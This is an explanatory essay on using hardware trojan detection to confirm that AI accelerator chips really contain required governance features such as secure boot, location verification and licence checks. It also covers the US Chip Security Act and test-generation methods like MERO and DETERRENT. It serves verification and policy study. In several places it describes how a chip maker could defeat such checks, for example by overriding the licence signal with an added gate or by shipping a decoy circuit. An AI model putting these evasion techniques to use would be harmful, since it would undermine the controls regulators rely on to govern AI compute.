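# Using hardware trojan detection to confirm that AI chips contain a required governance feature

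## Governance features, hardware trojans and how a chip is made

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic behind neural networks. Nvidia's H100, a widely used one, has about 80 billion transistors. Researchers and legislators have proposed building governance features into such chips. A governance feature is a circuit, with its firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip's internal controllers), that lets somebody check or enforce rules on the chip's use or location. For example, an export rule might require a chip to prove where it is, or a treaty might require it to count the operations it performs.

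Any such rule raises the question of whether chips that leave the factory really contain the feature. The verifier, perhaps a regulator or another state, is the party that needs convincing, and the prover is the party whose chips are checked. The verifier receives a sealed package, and the feature's circuit may take up a tiny fraction of the silicon inside.

Engineers have worked for about two decades on methods to help chip buyers detect hardware trojans, which are unwanted circuits that someone has inserted during design or manufacture. It is less obvious whether these methods can also confirm that a required governance feature is present. The answer depends a good deal on where in the chip's design or manufacture the feature could have gone missing.

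### From hardware description to finished chip

Take as an example a small block that checks a licence and keeps the accelerator's arithmetic units idle until the check succeeds.

Designers first write the block in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The text looks like program code, but it describes registers and logic that will exist side by side in silicon. Design firms also buy many ready-made blocks from other companies. Cheating is easiest at this stage. A designer can leave out the licence block, include it but connect its output to nothing, or use a supplier's block that contains a condition nobody asked for. A person reading the source could see any of these changes, provided that the prover hands over the source and it matches the chip being inspected.

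Synthesis software then translates the description into a netlist, the list of the design's logic gates and the connections between them. To optimise the design, the software deletes logic that has no effect on any output, so it can remove a licence block that was accidentally left unconnected. Deliberate changes can be very small. One OR gate added to the wire that carries "licence valid", with its second input held at 1, makes the signal always indicate a valid licence while leaving every gate of the check in place. Around this point, engineers also add test circuitry that lets a tester load and read the chip's internal registers. This circuitry can serve as a back door if it remains usable after the chip is sold.

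The next step is the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip that the factory uses to manufacture it. Placement and routing software determines where each gate sits and how the wires run. Some area always has no useful logic, and the software fills it with inert cells. Someone with access to the layout file can replace these cells with working gates, or cut and reroute a wire.

Most AI chip designers don't own a factory, so they send the layout to a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan for leading accelerators. The foundry makes a set of masks, the patterned plates it uses to print each layer onto a silicon wafer. It could alter the layout before making the masks. It could also change the chemical doping of a few transistors so that a gate always gives the same output, which leaves the wiring unchanged. Since one mask set prints every wafer, a change in the masks appears in every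 chip, unless the foundry keeps a second set.

The foundry or a contractor tests the wafer, cuts it into dies and packages the good ones. Accelerator dies are usually packaged together with stacks of memory. If the governance feature is on its own die, someone could leave out or swap that die at this stage.

During final test, the last stage of manufacture, the manufacturer blows fuses (one-time switches that store keys, turn off defective units and lock the debugging ports) and then loads firmware. A die with a correctly made licence block can leave the factory with a fuse that disables the block, or with firmware that never calls it. Two chips made from the same masks can therefore differ in whether the governance feature works, and the firmware can change again years after the sale.

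### The features that a rule might require

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Several need nothing on the chip, such as cloud billing records, customer identity checks and electricity meters at the data centre. Most of the proposals that do need a circuit fall into five kinds.

Secure boot is the most ordinary of the five kinds of governance feature, and many products already include it. It needs a root of trust, a small block with a key or digest fixed in read-only memory or fuses. This block checks the firmware's signature and must control whether the chip's processors start. The other four kinds depend heavily on secure boot, because anyone who can replace the firmware can often make the rest of the chip report whatever they like.

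Location verification needs a signing circuit that holds a private key no software can read out and controls every use of that key. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it and replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip within *d* = *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply in 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Slow networks can only make the chip look farther away than it is. The bound fails if the owner extracts the key and installs it in another machine close to the server, so the circuit must protect the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) presents the feature partly as a convenience for owners, who could show cheaply that they still have their chips.

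With offline licensing, the owner can fetch a licence and carry it to the chip, which need not be connected to anything. The chip needs a stored public key, a signature checker and some memory of which licences it has already used. Together, these must control a signal that the main arithmetic needs in order to run. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, described a security module that ties the chip's operation to a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically.

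Usage metering needs a counter and storage that survives a power cut. The counter must be placed where no relevant operation can bypass it and no firmware can reset it. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips, but engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest option against an adversary and suggests them for domestic rules where the operators cooperate.

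The fifth kind is a guarantee processor, a separate processor that sits in a tamper-resistant enclosure and must control all instructions and data passing between the accelerator and the outside world. This would let it meter, license and report in one place. It is also a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much routing everything through it would reduce performance.

A design by the researcher James Petrie, which Ansari summarises, combines licensing and metering. Thousands of small blocks spread over the chip each hold a usage allowance. Computation uses up the allowance, and a new licence replenishes it. Each block has its own digital signature checker, a public key in memory whose contents the masks fix, and a source of random numbers that stops the owner from replaying an old licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most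 400 million transistors, or half a percent of those in an H100, which is consistent with Ansari's figure of under 1% of die area.

The two architectures pose different problems for an inspector. A guarantee processor is one recognisable object, but the inspector has to worry about a single path that bypasses it. Petrie's blocks have no such path, but the inspector would have to confirm that thousands of them are present, scattered among ordinary logic, and that each one gates something.

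Apart from secure boot and the debugging counters, little of this exists. Ansari rates on-chip metering as needing research and development, meaning that it is plausible but lacks working prototypes. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough. It also argues that governance hardware should meet the modest standard of making tampering evident, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections do for nuclear material, because nobody can promise hardware that a state cannot break. Even this standard is demanding, because someone must be able to inspect the hardware and recognize tampering.

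### Hardware trojans and the ways to find them

A hardware trojan is an unauthorised change to a chip's circuit, usually with a trigger that activates it and a payload that does the harm. The trigger is typically something that ordinary use and testing almost never produce, such as one particular 64-bit value on an internal bus or a counter reaching a very large number. The payload might leak a key, corrupt a result or shut the chip down. Some trojans have no trigger and are always active.

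A trojan targeting the licence block described earlier could stay inactive until a certain sequence appeared in the incoming data, then force the "licence valid" wire to 1. Until then, the chip would correctly refuse expired licences, however long an inspector watched it.

Other ways of cheating fit the definition of a hardware trojan less well. The feature may be missing, or the prover may supply a decoy, a working copy that answers tests but does not control the chip. In most trojan research, the foundry is the suspect and an honest designer provides the netlist to help catch it, whereas here a prover who designs its own chips may be the one cheating. The verifier does have one advantage over someone searching for trojans, because it knows what to look for.

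There are four families of detection method:

- Logic testing feeds chosen inputs to the chip and compares its outputs with those that the design should give.
- Side-channel analysis measures the chip's power draw, electromagnetic emission or delays, and looks for a departure from what the declared circuit would produce.
- Golden-chip-free detection replaces the trusted sample with simulation, on-chip test structures, or comparisons within or between the tested chips.
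- Imaging takes pictures of the chip's layers, usually by grinding a sample away layer by layer under an electron microscope, and compares them with the layout.

A side channel is a physical by-product of computation, such as current draw, that reveals what a circuit is doing. Each gate draws a small pulse of current when it switches, so an added or missing circuit changes the total. To detect the change, testers need to know the expected total, which they traditionally get by measuring a golden chip, a sample trusted to match the declared design. A golden chip is hard to get when the only party that can make the chip is also the party under suspicion.

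Even unmodified chips measure differently from a golden chip because of process variation, the unintended manufacturing differences between chips of the same design. These differences make some transistors slightly faster or leakier than others, and a change in the circuit is detectable only if its effect stands out from them. One of Petrie's blocks would contain about one two-millionth of an H100's transistors. If power were proportional to transistor count, a variation of even 0.01% would hide the block, so detecting it requires a more local measurement than the whole chip's power.

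### What the law requires

The US Chip Security Act is the nearest thing to a legal requirement for a governance feature, but as of early December 2026 it is not yet law. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quoted a draft that gave exporters 180 days before every covered chip had to be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. In July, a report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) said the Act was going into a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence authorisation bill.

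Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, announced his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). People familiar with the talks told Eastland that his was the last approval the negotiators needed (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the Act to the final defence package, which Congress still had to release and pass.

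The rewritten Act does not require hardware. In its cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office described the committee's version as calling for mechanisms that might be on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. It estimated a cost of $12 million through 2031 for ten staff to write rules, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The estimate includes no money for a laboratory to examine chips.

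In June, the Act's Republican sponsor in the House, Huizenga (2026), gave a fuller definition of a chip security mechanism in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*: "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". Periodic audits at the buyer's site, location checks by ping that run in software or firmware, and attestations by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for would all count. Under another clause, nothing in the amendment directs the Secretary of Commerce to mandate location verification that needs physical changes to hardware, or any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". An offline licence that stops the chip on expiry looks very much like a kill switch. Read strictly, the clause limits what the Act orders the Secretary to do. Whether it also prevents the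 Secretary from choosing to require such a mechanism is a question for lawyers.

Huizenga's text is a proposed amendment, and the final wording may differ, though probably not on this point. Eastland's sources spoke of minimal changes to the bills in the final negotiations, and she writes that the Act would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism".

Audits without any hardware also have weaknesses. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an owner who knows the date can move things before the auditors come. Rehman also objects that the timetable has become slow. The basic requirement would now take effect up to a year after enactment. An assessment of enhanced mechanisms would follow at two years, and the Secretary could then take another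 two years to require them.

The enhanced stage might involve hardware. Huizenga's text requires the assessment to examine methods that prevent tampering with chips and to estimate the cost of defeating those methods at scale. Foundries that only fabricate chips would have no duty to add anything to them, but the Secretary could require anyone involved in design or manufacture to supply information for a register of exported chips, including essential information about their security mechanisms. A verifier would want much more information, starting with the netlist.

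Meanwhile, the market is moving towards software. According to Eastland, Nvidia announced in the week of Scott's endorsement that it would require a class of cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence program, which can track where processors are for government audits. Such software still depends on the chip, because a location report can be trusted only if a key inside the chip signs it and the owner cannot copy that key or load firmware that misuses it. Even a rule that software alone can satisfy therefore relies on a root of trust and a key store that somebody may one day have to inspect.

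## Stating what must be confirmed: present, connected and unaltered

A verifier inspecting a root of trust, a licence block or any other governance feature must confirm that it is present, connected and unaltered. The feature is present if its circuit exists on the die, connected if it controls what it should, and unaltered if it matches its declared design with nothing added or removed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets similar conditions for relying on a chip's own security features. The prover's chips must have them, they must be unusually secure, and the prover must use them in particular ways. RAND, an American research institute, issued this as a working paper, before peer review.

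### Three hypotheses and their alternatives

A claim becomes testable once it has a stated alternative, the situation the verifier wants to rule out. A test can then err by passing a chip that does not meet the claim (false acceptance) or by failing one that does (false rejection).

Confirming that the feature is "present" means ruling out that it is missing. Its absence may not be obvious from outside, because firmware on one of the chip's general-purpose controllers, or a separate chip elsewhere on the board, can check a signature just as a dedicated circuit would. A false acceptance means passing a chip that has only such a substitute. A false rejection could come from a noisy measurement, or from looking in the wrong place because the designer moved the block between two versions of the chip.

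The alternative to "connected" is a decoy, meaning that the chip's arithmetic units keep running whatever the licence block decides. False acceptance means passing a chip with a decoy. A test could also wrongly fail a genuine feature, for example if the chip finishes the work already in its queue before it stops. For this claim too, the verifier has to decide in advance on a number, which is the share of the arithmetic that may escape the licence. Suppose that 500 of the ten thousand blocks in Petrie's design control nothing, and that each block should control an equal share of the arithmetic. Then 5% of the chip's arithmetic escapes the licence, and the owner of 100,000 such chips has unlicensed capacity equal to that of 5,000 chips.

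Confirming that the feature is unaltered means ruling out changes to it. For example, a usage counter might skip every second operation, or a signature checker might accept a second key that only the prover holds. False acceptance means missing such a change. False rejection happens easily because legitimate chips also differ from their first declared design. Manufacturers fix bugs between mask versions and use fuses to turn off defective units. The declaration therefore has to cover firmware and fuse settings and state which version it describes. The declaration also has to remain true after the inspection. Owners can often disable secure boot, and Baker and colleagues count switching it off as tampering.

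A chip can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. If an OR gate just outside the licence block overrides its output, the block is present and its gates are unaltered, but it does not control the chip. A block that has been altered to accept a second key may still be connected and stop the chip when an ordinary licence expires. A verifier who checks only that the feature is present would pass both chips.

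### Missed trojans and accepted imitations

An inspector looking for hardware trojans will accept a bad chip if they miss a circuit that is there, whereas an inspector checking for a governance feature will accept one if they detect a circuit that isn't there. Both errors are false acceptances, but as measurement errors the first is a missed detection and the second is a false alarm.

False alarms in published trojan detection results have a different consequence when the detector is reused to confirm that a feature is present. Suppose a detector finds 95% of inserted circuits and raises a false alarm on 10% of clean chips. A buyer looking for trojans might be satisfied with it, since a false alarm only means testing a good chip again. As a presence check, the same detector would accept 10% of the chips that lack the feature.

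It is also safer for a verifier to presume that the feature is missing and to set a limit on how often a chip without it may pass. Trojan hunters usually treat a chip as clean until a measurement departs from what they expect. If a verifier likewise presumed that the feature was present until something looked wrong, a weak test would favour the prover.

Even that limit is hard to calculate when the prover may be cheating. Suppose a power measurement accepts 99% of genuine chips and 0.1% of chips whose designer simply left the feature out. A pass then multiplies the odds that the feature is present by 0.99/0.001, or 990. Now suppose the prover has added a cheap circuit that draws the same current. The test accepts 99% of these chips as well, so a pass multiplies the odds by 1 and the verifier has learned nothing. The false acceptance rate that counts is the one for the best imitation within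 the prover's means:

*F* = max P(accept | *s*), taken over every imitation *s* that the prover could afford to build.

Estimating *F* requires people who try hard to build imitations, because tests on genuine chips cannot measure it. The estimate can rise when someone thinks of a better imitation.

False rejection is still harmful. A failed inspection may amount to accusing a company or a state of cheating across a whole product line, because the chips share their masks. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in steps, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary pauses or partial penalties. Huizenga's proposed text for the Chip Security Act would allow reasonable time to verify or repair a security mechanism before anyone had to report its failure. Such steps make a false rejection less damaging,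 which lets the verifier use a stricter test.

### What is easier and harder about a wanted circuit

Someone looking for a trojan doesn't know what it does, where it is or what activates it. If the trigger is a single 64-bit value, finding it by trying a billion random inputs per second would take about 585 years on average. The verifier of a governance feature has the feature's design, perhaps including its position on the die, and can activate it on command. Sending one valid licence and one expired licence takes a moment, and the verifier can repeat the test as often as the measurement requires. Chip designers already look for wanted circuits in this way when they search a suspected copy for a watermark that proves ownership.

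The rule can also require the designer to make the feature testable, for example by adding a mode in which the feature runs while the rest of the chip idles, or test registers on the wires that leave the block. However, the test registers could be used as a back door, and a prover could build a chip that obeys the feature only in test mode. Some tests would therefore have to look like ordinary use.

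The harder part is that the prover now gains by imitating a known signature. Each extra gate in a trojan adds to the risk of discovery, but a decoy is meant to be found, and the verifier has made public what it should look like. The best decoy may be an exact copy of the real circuit. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) mentions OpenTitan, a root of trust with an open-source hardware design. A prover could place a copy of such a design on a die and boot the processors by another route. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility in a footnote, which says that the verifier of an open-source root of trust would need to confirm that it is a working part of the rest of the chip, "rather than e.g., being a decoy".

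A power measurement or an image of such a block would correctly show that it is present but, however precise, would not show whether it is connected. That takes a different kind of test, which measures how the rest of the chip behaves. A prover with much to gain from unlicensed computing could also easily spare the silicon for a decoy, since even a full set of Petrie's blocks would take up very little of an H100.

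Knowing the design helps least with confirming that the feature is unaltered. The verifier knows what the feature should be but not how someone may have changed it, which is the original trojan problem. A changed doping pattern that leaves the wiring intact is as hard to see inside a licence block as anywhere else. The search area is much smaller, though, and Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only certain components, such as a known security module.

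How much of the chip must be inspected depends on where the verifier draws the boundary. An unaltered block can fail because a circuit outside it holds its reset wire on, or supplies a slow clock, which makes licences last longer than they should. The inspection therefore has to cover the block, whatever feeds it and whatever it is meant to control. For a guarantee processor, that includes all of the chip's external connections, which could occupy much of its edge.

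### Distrusting the foundry, the designer or both

How much work remains depends on whom the verifier suspects. Buyers of secure processors usually trust both that the design is secure and that the factory made the chip to that design. Bellemare separates these two kinds of trust, and either can be misplaced even when the other is justified.

Suppose first that the regulator distrusts only the foundry, perhaps because a cooperative domestic company designs the chip and a foreign factory makes it. The designer hands over the true netlist and layout, points out the feature and signs only approved firmware. The regulator can see from the netlist that the feature is present and connected in the design, so all three claims depend only on whether the finished chip matches that design. This is the usual case in trojan research.

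If only the designer is under suspicion, the verifier can do much of the inspection on files instead of silicon. An honest foundry manufactures the layout it receives, so the verifier could ask it for that layout. But a match between the layout and the declared design is weak evidence that the licence check works, because a dishonest designer can put the OR gate that defeats the check into the declared netlist itself. The chip would then be "unaltered" relative to its declaration, yet its licence check would not work. Baker and colleagues therefore conclude that, if the designer is untrusted, the verifier must check both that the hardware matches the claimed design and that the claimed design has no backdoors.

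The designer also has powers that don't appear in any layout. It normally signs firmware updates, so it could disable the feature after the inspection. Baker and colleagues propose revoking that signing key, and think it may be feasible to give the verifier the authority to approve firmware instead. The designer would also normally supply the reference values against which a verifier compares measurements of the chip's firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two parties could instead create these values together by emulating a correct start-up on hardware that protects each side's secrets.

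The chip's private key must also be secret. Bellemare separately assumes that nobody learned this root key during manufacture. The feature could be present, connected and unaltered in every gate while the chip's maker kept a copy of the key and used it to forge location reports from another machine. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard protecting this key as the main security problem for on-chip location checks. Inspecting the circuit can show where the key is stored and what can read it, but it can't show that no copy exists.

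The hardest case is when the verifier trusts neither the designer nor the manufacturer, as when one state inspects chips that another state's companies designed and made. Baker and colleagues consider a coordinated government effort in which designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all collude against the verifier. The verifier must then check any document or sample from the prover before using it as a reference. Baker and colleagues describe comparing the physical chip with the claimed layout, then the layout with the claimed netlist, including a check for analogue additions, which a list of logic gates would not show. The verifier would still have to search the design for backdoors.

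Some of these steps are still unsolved. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to the hardware description among the open research problems. An alternative is to re-run the design software and check whether it produces the same layout, but the software may give a different result each time, and the computation is heavy. They cite an Amazon figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores working on a single modern design. Firmware is also hard to confirm, because in secure boot the first firmware to run also reports on itself, and a malicious version could falsely report that it is clean. They suggest imaging the memory that holds this firmware, ideally only the part for the first stage of start-up.

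Several computer security experts said in interviews that these scenarios differ from the ones they usually study. Detection rates from experiments with an honest designer are therefore probably too optimistic for a treaty between rivals.

### The owner's opposite claim

The chip's owner worries instead that the feature may do more than its declared function. A location circuit could also leak data, or a usage counter could stop the chip on a signal from abroad. For the owner, false acceptance means installing a feature with hidden functions, and false rejection means turning away a harmless chip. Bellemare quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who calls a sealed low-level controller a "cop-chip". Designers hide its workings from the rest of the computer so that nobody can bypass it, and Doctorow asks what happens if somebody turns it against the owner.

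The owner won't mind if the feature is missing or disconnected, but both the owner and the verifier want to know that nobody has added anything. A circuit that bypasses the feature or spies through it would be an addition to the declared design, so one comparison of the chip with an agreed netlist could serve both sides. Baker and colleagues propose something close to this for monitoring devices attached to AI clusters. Provers would scan the devices, take apart a random sample and oversee manufacture to confirm that each device is the vetted one "with no additions".

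In July 2025, a dispute began over the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia developed to comply with US restrictions on exports to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that a White House plan had called that month for exploring location verification on advanced chips. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over what Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates as "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors". The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, according to Tang's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025). Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that the regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation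 and proof.

Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The following Tuesday it published a longer reply in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, as BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025) reported. The reply recommended independent validation as a principle of product security but gave readers no way to check the H20, so buyers who already distrusted Nvidia had no new reason to trust it. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent firms notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). China and the US were also in a dispute over market access, so the notices are weak evidence that anyone had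 found something in the chip.

The two sides may not have been contradicting each other. Nvidia distinguishes hard-wired controls from optional software that the user controls. But software can track a chip if the hardware can prove its identity, and Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that modern GPUs can do so cryptographically. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence tracking program in December 2025, and CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. A chip can therefore have no backdoor and still be traceable once its owner installs the right program, so the owner's claim has to specify the firmware and software as well as the circuit.

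The regulator's word "vulnerabilities" also widens the claim, because it covers honest mistakes in the declared design as well as backdoors added in secret. Comparing a chip with that design would reveal the backdoors but not the mistakes, which could let an intruder in just as well.

### The Clipper comparison

Nvidia and other critics of mandatory features compare them to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted voice and data but attached a "Law Enforcement Access Field" to each conversation that let the government recover the key. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposed the original Chip Security Act, says that an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in 1994 that allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor, and that the chip was never widely adopted.

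*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Matt Blaze, 1994) describes the best-known flaw in the Clipper chip, a false acceptance. A receiving chip checked the access field with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a user could try forged fields until the chip accepted one, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The conversation was then encrypted as usual, but the government could not use the field. The chip checked that something resembling the required feature was present, but could not detect that it did nothing.

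The comparison with Clipper is only partly fair as an argument against governance features in general. Clipper existed to give a third party access to private conversations, but a circuit that signs location challenges gives nobody access to the owner's data, provided it does only what its design declares. It also would not be secret, whereas Nvidia's post objects to a "secret backdoor". Nvidia's other argument, about single points of failure, applies to declared features too. If every accelerator needs a licence to run, a stolen licensing key or a bug in the checker could stop many of them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that the same chips would be in American and allied hospitals and military systems.

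The Act says only that it does not direct anyone to require kill switches or backdoors. Supporters, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *The Chip Security Act*, overstate this clause when they answer that the bill forbids them. Huizenga's text does require the Secretary of Commerce to analyse whether enhanced mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities. According to Infobae, Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, plans a bill next year that would require advanced processors to verify a licence, so the question will probably return in a stronger form.

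### Claims, alternatives and candidate tests

The candidate tests below come from trojan detection and from the checks that Baker and colleagues propose. Some are much better than others at detecting a determined imitator.

| Claim | Alternative | Candidate tests | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present: the die contains the declared circuit | The feature is missing, and firmware or another chip responds in its place | Commands with known correct responses; power or electromagnetic measurements; images of sample chips | A circuit or program built to imitate the expected signature |
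| Connected: the feature controls what it should control | A decoy, or a feature that controls only part of the chip | Withholding a licence and measuring whether arithmetic continues; tracing the feature's output wires | A bypass that stays inactive during the test |
| Unaltered: the feature matches its declared design | A changed circuit, firmware version or fuse setting | Comparing images with the layout and the layout with the netlist; side-channel comparison between chips; firmware measurement | A change too small for the test to detect, or a backdoor in the declared design |
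| The owner's claim: the feature does nothing beyond its declared function | Hidden access, tracking or shutdown, or an accidental vulnerability | The same comparisons as for "unaltered", with a review of the design and software by experts the owner trusts | A flaw that the reviewers overlook |

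## Logic testing: making the feature respond

Logic testing is the cheapest way to inspect a chip, since it needs no microscope and leaves the chip intact. It also works well despite process variation, because a slightly leaky transistor still produces the same 0 or 1. The hard part is choosing the inputs, at least when the target is a trojan.

### Why factory tests miss trojans

Manufacturers already run logic tests on every chip to find defects. Engineers usually model a defect as a single wire stuck at 0 or at 1. For each wire in the netlist, software searches for an input that would change some output if that wire were stuck. One input can check many wires, so a small processor may need only a few hundred inputs.

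A trojan's gates are not in the netlist, so the software generates no tests for them. The original wires work as designed until the trigger occurs, so the chip passes unless an input triggers the trojan. The factory's inputs put almost every wire at 0 and at 1 at some point, but a trigger can require several wires to have unusual values at the same moment. In *DETERRENT*, Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2022) inserted 100 trojans into a simulated 16-bit teaching processor, and the 796 inputs that a standard commercial tool had produced for the processor triggered none of them.

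After a logic test triggers the trojan, the trojan's effect must also reach an output that the tester can read. Some payloads never have such an effect. *A Survey Report on Hardware Trojan Detection by Multiple-Parameter Side-Channel Analysis* (Katte and Fernandez, 2023) describes trojans that leak a secret by radio emission and leave the chip's own signals unchanged.

### The chance of reaching a rare trigger

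Suppose a trigger needs *q* conditions to hold at once, and a random input satisfies each one independently with probability *p*. The input then activates the trigger with probability *p*^*q*. Activating the trigger takes 1/*p*^*q* random inputs on average, and about three times as many give a 95% chance of activating it at least once.

Gohil and colleagues call a wire rare if it takes one of its two values with probability below 0.1. If four independent conditions each hold with probability *p* = 0.1, a random input meets all four with probability 10⁻⁴, so a tester needs 10,000 inputs on average. At a million inputs per second, that takes a hundredth of a second. With 12 conditions the probability falls to 10⁻¹², and testing at the same rate takes 11.6 days on average, or about 35 days for a 95% chance of success. With 16 conditions the average is over 300 years. Each further condition requires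 the attacker to add perhaps one more gate and multiplies the testing time by ten.

Conditions in a real circuit are not independent, and how rare they are depends on the circuit. *Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing* (Gaikwad, Cruz et al., 2021) gives figures for two trojans with eight trigger conditions each. The trigger probability was 2 × 10⁻⁶ in a serial-port controller and 10⁻⁹, or 2,000 times lower, in a standard benchmark circuit.

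Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. *MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) reports that a benchmark circuit of only 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers of up to four wires. Including the places where the payload could act brings the total to about 100 billion different trojans.

### MERO

Chakraborty and colleagues therefore settled for a statistical method. An attacker who wants a rare trigger will probably build it from wires that seldom take a certain value. If the test inputs push each of these wires to its rare value many times, the right combination is likely to come up along the way. MERO, short for "multiple excitation of rare occurrence", does this in four steps:

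1. Simulate the trusted netlist with 100,000 random inputs and record how often each wire is 0 and how often it is 1. List the wires that take one value with a probability below a threshold, which was 0.2 in the main experiments.
2. For each random input, count how many of the listed wires take their rare value, and sort the inputs so that those with the highest counts come first.
3. Go through the sorted inputs and flip their bits one at a time, keeping any flip that brings more of the listed wires to their rare values.
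4. Keep the modified input if it helps a wire that has not yet taken its rare value *N* times. Stop when every listed wire has done so.

A short calculation shows why a larger *N* helps and where it stops helping. About *N*/*p*₁ random inputs will give the first wire its rare value *N* times. Among that many inputs, the expected number that satisfy all *q* conditions is

*S* = (*N*/*p*₁) × *p*₁*p*₂…*p*_*q* = *N* × *p*₂*p*₃…*p*_*q*.

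With *N* = 1,000, four conditions and every probability at 0.2, *S* is 8, so the trojan would very likely trigger. If every probability is 0.01, *S* falls to 0.001. The bit flips raise the chance of triggering by favouring inputs that satisfy many conditions together, but they can't make up for several more conditions or much rarer ones.

The experiments simulated eight standard benchmark circuits with about 1,000 to 6,500 wires each. Chakraborty and colleagues sampled 100,000 random trojans for each of the five simpler circuits and 10,000 for each of the three that contain memory elements. They assumed a tester could load and read all the internal registers. The table gives average results with *N* = 1,000.

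| Inputs | Two conditions: triggered | Two conditions: detected | Four conditions: triggered | Four conditions: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory tests for defects | 74.6% | 58.1% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 98.8% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 99.4% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

MERO needed 14,534 inputs on average, about 85% fewer than the random set. Generating and checking them took an average of 13.5 hours per circuit on a workstation of the time.

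The random inputs did surprisingly well. On two circuits they detected 5 and 8 percentage points more of the four-condition trojans than MERO did. The threshold of 0.2 explains much of this. If four independent conditions are each exactly at that threshold, all four hold for one input in 625, so 100,000 random inputs would trigger the trojan about 160 times. MERO's advantage was clearer for trojans that activated only after their condition had occurred a set number of times, up to 32. In the hardest circuit, MERO detected 77% of these, compared with 47% for random inputs.

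### Newer test generators

MERO does not scale well. Gohil and colleagues report that it reached only 0.2% of the triggers in a MIPS processor, which is a simple design but much larger than most of the benchmark circuits. *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans* (Lyu and Mishra, 2021) presents TARMAC, a program that looks for large groups of rare wires that can all take their rare values together, then computes an input that achieves this instead of leaving it to chance. TARMAC outperformed MERO by a factor of 71 on average.

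DETERRENT (Gohil et al.) searches for such groups with reinforcement learning. A logic solver first finds which pairs of rare wires can take their rare values at the same time. A learning agent then builds a group one wire at a time, and its reward is the square of the group's size, which favours large groups. Finally, the solver turns each of the largest groups into one input. In the 16-bit processor, which has 23,511 gates and 1,005 rare wires, 1,304 of these inputs triggered 97% of the inserted trojans. TARMAC triggered all of them with 25,000 inputs, while 25,000 random inputs triggered none.

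DETERRENT's test sets are on average 169 times shorter than those of earlier methods, but two circuits, with reductions of 663 and 514 times, dominate that average. The reductions for the other five circuits were between 1.01 and 5.08 times. More usefully, DETERRENT kept working as triggers grew from four conditions towards twelve, where an earlier learning method failed. All three programs need a trusted netlist, which a verifier does not have if they suspect the designer.

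*COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for a buyer who knows an off-the-shelf processor's instruction set but has no access to its design. The method uses an open-source processor with the same or a similar instruction set to find internal events that ordinary programs rarely cause, such as a misaligned memory access. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then writes a short program meant to cause each event. If the program fails to compile, never finishes or doesn't cause the event, the software sends the model the error and asks for a correction. The buyer then runs the finished programs on the suspect processor.

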